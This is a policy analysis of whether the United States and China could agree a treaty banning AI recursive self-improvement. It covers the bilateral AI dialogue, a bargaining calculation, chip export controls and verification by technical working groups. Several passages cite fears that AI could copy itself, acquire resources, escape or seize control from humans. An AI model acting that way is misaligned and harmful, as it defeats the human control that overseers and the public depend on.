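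On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is a change of tone from a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but it is much too vague to count as support for a ban.

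The administration's more specific statements come from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He could hold both views under a treaty that froze the American lead, but much less easily under one that let China catch up.

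On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for more than this, though not for a ban. They requested shared standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists the signatories. They include Casar, Lieu, Whitesides and Ansari, who have all sponsored AI bills, but Khanna did not sign. The letter is probably a better guide than Khanna's speeches to what most Democrats would support now, though "red lines" could one day include RSI.

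The companies disagree with Khanna on the same point. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called in September for slower frontier development. Amodei nonetheless opposes stopping. Senators who wanted a speed limit could cite the industry's support, but supporters of a ban would have to overcome industry lobbyists.

### What Beijing says it wants

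Chinese officials talk about human control of AI more readily than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in Global Times' paraphrase. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, already listed among future risks that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

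This language fits quite well with one definition of an RSI ban, under which people must approve each important step in building a new model. Such a rule would keep AI under human control, as Xi puts it, and leave human judgement in command, as Bessent puts it. Neither phrase implies a limit on computing power, and neither man has said that AI should stop helping to develop AI.

China also has reasons to want AI to spread quickly. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% penetration by 2030. A ban on RSI would fit that plan if existing models were good enough for Chinese factories and offices. A country that focuses more on using AI than on building the most advanced model might even give up less by signing. But Chinese leaders would have to be confident that they weren't also giving up the technology that would decide the next war.

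The two countries also differ on who should make the rules. Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue showed that China was moving towards the American model of AI governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) also gives the UN a central role, and Beijing has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. A bilateral treaty could fit this position if other countries could join later on fair terms, and the ban would need them to join anyway.

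China's arms control record suggests which terms it might accept. It has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. It signed the nuclear test ban but, like the United States, never ratified it. In 2020 it refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear forces because its own were much smaller. In July 2024 it suspended separate nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

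Beijing has accepted intrusive chemical inspections under rules that applied equally to other producers, but it has refused to negotiate nuclear limits while it was far behind. A treaty that required each country to stop at its current level of AI would be more like those nuclear limits. The 2024 suspension also suggests that China might stop cooperating on AI because of an unrelated dispute.

The Chinese companies' silence when Khanna wrote to them is weaker evidence, because a company there would take a large risk by promising an American congressman that it would slow down or admit inspectors before the Chinese government had decided its position.

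### What the dialogue has produced

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, but it showed that Xi was willing to endorse the principle of human control.

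Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That insight would be useful even if no treaty followed, though Chinese officials presumably realize that they would learn similar things about the United States.

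Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September, as part of the regular trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Because the same people discuss AI safety and tariffs, they can offer something in return for a concession, but any trade dispute can also affect the AI talks. When He and Bessent spoke on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about new American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

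At the end of Xi's state visit in September, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House statement was similar, except that it called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI", as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

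The difference could cause trouble for anyone drafting a treaty. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for a future system that exceeds human abilities, whereas the White House uses it for existing technology. If a treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, Beijing could read the ban as covering almost nothing while Washington read it as ending the AI industry.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, and that the September agreement had called for one by the end of the year. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, and no agreement from it has been made public. If the session was postponed, the governments may still hold it in December.

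Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional forces. But Global Times' account of the meeting includes only a general remark by Xi about human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It doesn't restrict AI research, so a model could still help design its successor.

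The talks have given negotiators a channel and some shared phrases, but have not yet produced a published definition, limit or inspection. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in America's lead made him feel freer to approve talks.

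### The problem of second place

That confidence makes talks easier but a treaty harder to reach. A freeze, with both countries stopping on the same day, would keep the leading country ahead for as long as the treaty lasts. An equal ceiling, with both stopping at the same level of ability, would let the country that is behind keep working until it reaches that level, and the leader would gain nothing from having arrived first. China would prefer an equal ceiling, while most American politicians would prefer a freeze, including Khanna, who wants America to stay ahead.

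A simple calculation shows when any bargain is possible. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100. The winner takes everything, and there is a chance c of a catastrophe in which both get nothing. A country that puts its own chance of winning at w, if there is no catastrophe, expects the race to be worth

(1 − c) × w × 100

Each country will reject any deal that offers it less than its minimum demand, so the two can agree only if their minimums add up to 100 or less. Except where the table gives another figure, it assumes that the United States puts its own chance of winning at 70% and that both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

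| Beliefs | American minimum | Chinese minimum | Total | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China puts its own chance of winning at 30% | 63 | 27 | 90 | Yes |
| China puts its chance at 50% | 63 | 45 | 108 | No |
| China puts its chance at 50%; both put catastrophe at 20% | 56 | 40 | 96 | Yes |
| China puts its chance at 50% and catastrophe at 30% | 63 | 35 | 98 | Yes |
| Chip controls cut China's estimate of its chance from 50% to 40% | 63 | 36 | 99 | Yes |
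| The same controls raise the American estimate to 80% | 72 | 36 | 108 | No |

The numbers are invented, and real governments can't divide the benefits of AI so neatly. But the calculation separates two reasons a country may refuse a deal, which politicians tend to treat as one. The country may not fear the race, or it may expect to win, and persuading it requires different evidence in each case.

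The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why countries fight when a settlement would leave both better off. He added that they can fail to settle even when they agree on each side's odds of winning, if neither can trust the other to keep the bargain after gaining strength. An AI treaty would have this problem if a country could use the pause to build up its supply of chips.

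### Does a closed society have more to fear?

Khanna claims that China has more to fear from RSI, which in these terms means that Beijing should put the chance of catastrophe higher than Washington does. His claim has some support. The Communist Party has spent decades preventing any independent centre of power from forming in China, and a self-improving system that nobody controlled could become one. Closed political systems also tend to hide accidents. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. If engineers were similarly afraid to report that a model had escaped, their government might learn of it too late.

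But the Chinese state could react more forcefully once it knew. It can order companies to shut down with little legal argument, and it already filters the country's connections to the outside internet. More capable AI might also make censorship and surveillance cheaper, which would strengthen the party as long as the systems obeyed. One weakness of an open society is that its companies can legally do a great deal before the government finds out.

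Khanna is probably right that the party dislikes the idea of uncontrollable AI, but it can regulate Chinese laboratories without a treaty. It would need an agreement with Washington only if it also feared that an American system would escape and do damage in China, or that its own caution would let America win. The second fear could lead it to race as easily as to sign. Xi's statements about human control don't show which danger worries him more, which is what Khanna asked the intelligence agencies to find out.

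### Using chips as leverage

In a Lawfare article, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that Beijing is reluctant because of its position in the race. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI. Under their proposal, the United States would forgo throttling in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

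One way to slow Chinese AI is to cut off its supply of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the advanced chips that its companies had been renting in data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%. If the new rules stopped both completely, China would have about 60% of the forecast computing power. If China's computing power would otherwise have doubled every nine months, the loss would set it back by less than seven months.

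A setback of that size could matter in a close race, and the restrictions have already slowed some Chinese models, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). This is some evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that Washington has leverage, but there are several reasons to doubt that this leverage would produce a treaty.

The first problem is that a threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Washington imposed the November rules without offering to lift them in exchange for a pause, and Bessent defended chip limits as a way to preserve the American lead. If China expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by signing. Trump's position is also hard to bargain with. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only older chips, that he would accept selling none, and that China would make its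 own if America stopped selling.

China is already making its own chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "many years behind" and sees few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy. If he is right about the gap, the threat will remain useful for some time, but it will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

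China could also retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its curbs on exporting them to the United States, even though it had said that the new chip rules broke the leaders' understandings. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient but had "many options". The Straits Times suggests that Xi wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027. A direct ultimatum on AI before the congress might embarrass him by making patience look like weakness.

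As the last row of the table illustrates, throttling would lower China's estimate of its chances, but it could also make Washington more confident and therefore less willing to stop. Pressure creates room for a deal only if American leaders keep their demands modest when it works. This would take unusual restraint from an administration that describes the American lead as a defence.

Finally, the threat could damage the trust that inspections require. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Three days later Beijing accused Washington of trying to build a "technological iron curtain". Chinese officials who believe that accusation would assume American inspectors had come to find new ways to slow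 China down.

Salib and Goldstein are probably right that China won't agree to stay behind the United States permanently. A better offer would be for Washington to relax specific chip restrictions as inspectors confirmed each stage of a pause, and for both countries to accept the same eventual limits. China would then gain something from every step, and the United States could restore the restrictions if inspections stopped. However, the United States would give up part of its lead, and no senior figure in the administration has said that it should.

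### Starting with technical talks

Washington and Beijing could begin with working groups, without settling who would be ahead at the end. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on weaknesses both countries share, such as cybersecurity, and on managing crises. A working group could address these without requiring either country to stop anything.

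The Chinese side seems to have a fairly concrete agenda. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations. It expected the governments to discuss which AI risks count as major and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens if a country fails to report one. These questions are modest, but a treaty would have to answer all of them. An agreed definition of serious loss of control would be especially useful because it could later become the trigger for a shutdown.

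The two governments could also discuss testing before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, and Bessent has expressed interest in the same area. An RSI ban would need earlier checks, however, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

Technical groups have prepared the way for a treaty before. An international group of seismologists began work in 1976 on ways to detect underground nuclear explosions, 20 years before the test-ban treaty that relied on such methods opened for signature. The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow, and even two years may be too long if AI research speeds up as much as supporters of a ban fear.

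Recent military talks between the two countries have also moved slowly, even on ships and aircraft, which are far more familiar to both governments than AI agents are. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

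It would help if the governments gave a working group a six-month deadline to test, at a mock data centre, one method of detecting large training runs and publish whether it worked. American companies would not fall behind during the test, and China would not have to accept a limit. If the method failed, senators could still see which parts of a ban nobody yet knew how to verify.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. A ban on RSI won't be ready by then, but they could settle what counts as an AI incident and who answers the hotline in each capital. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that these were the "real questions". A president can settle both without a Senate vote.
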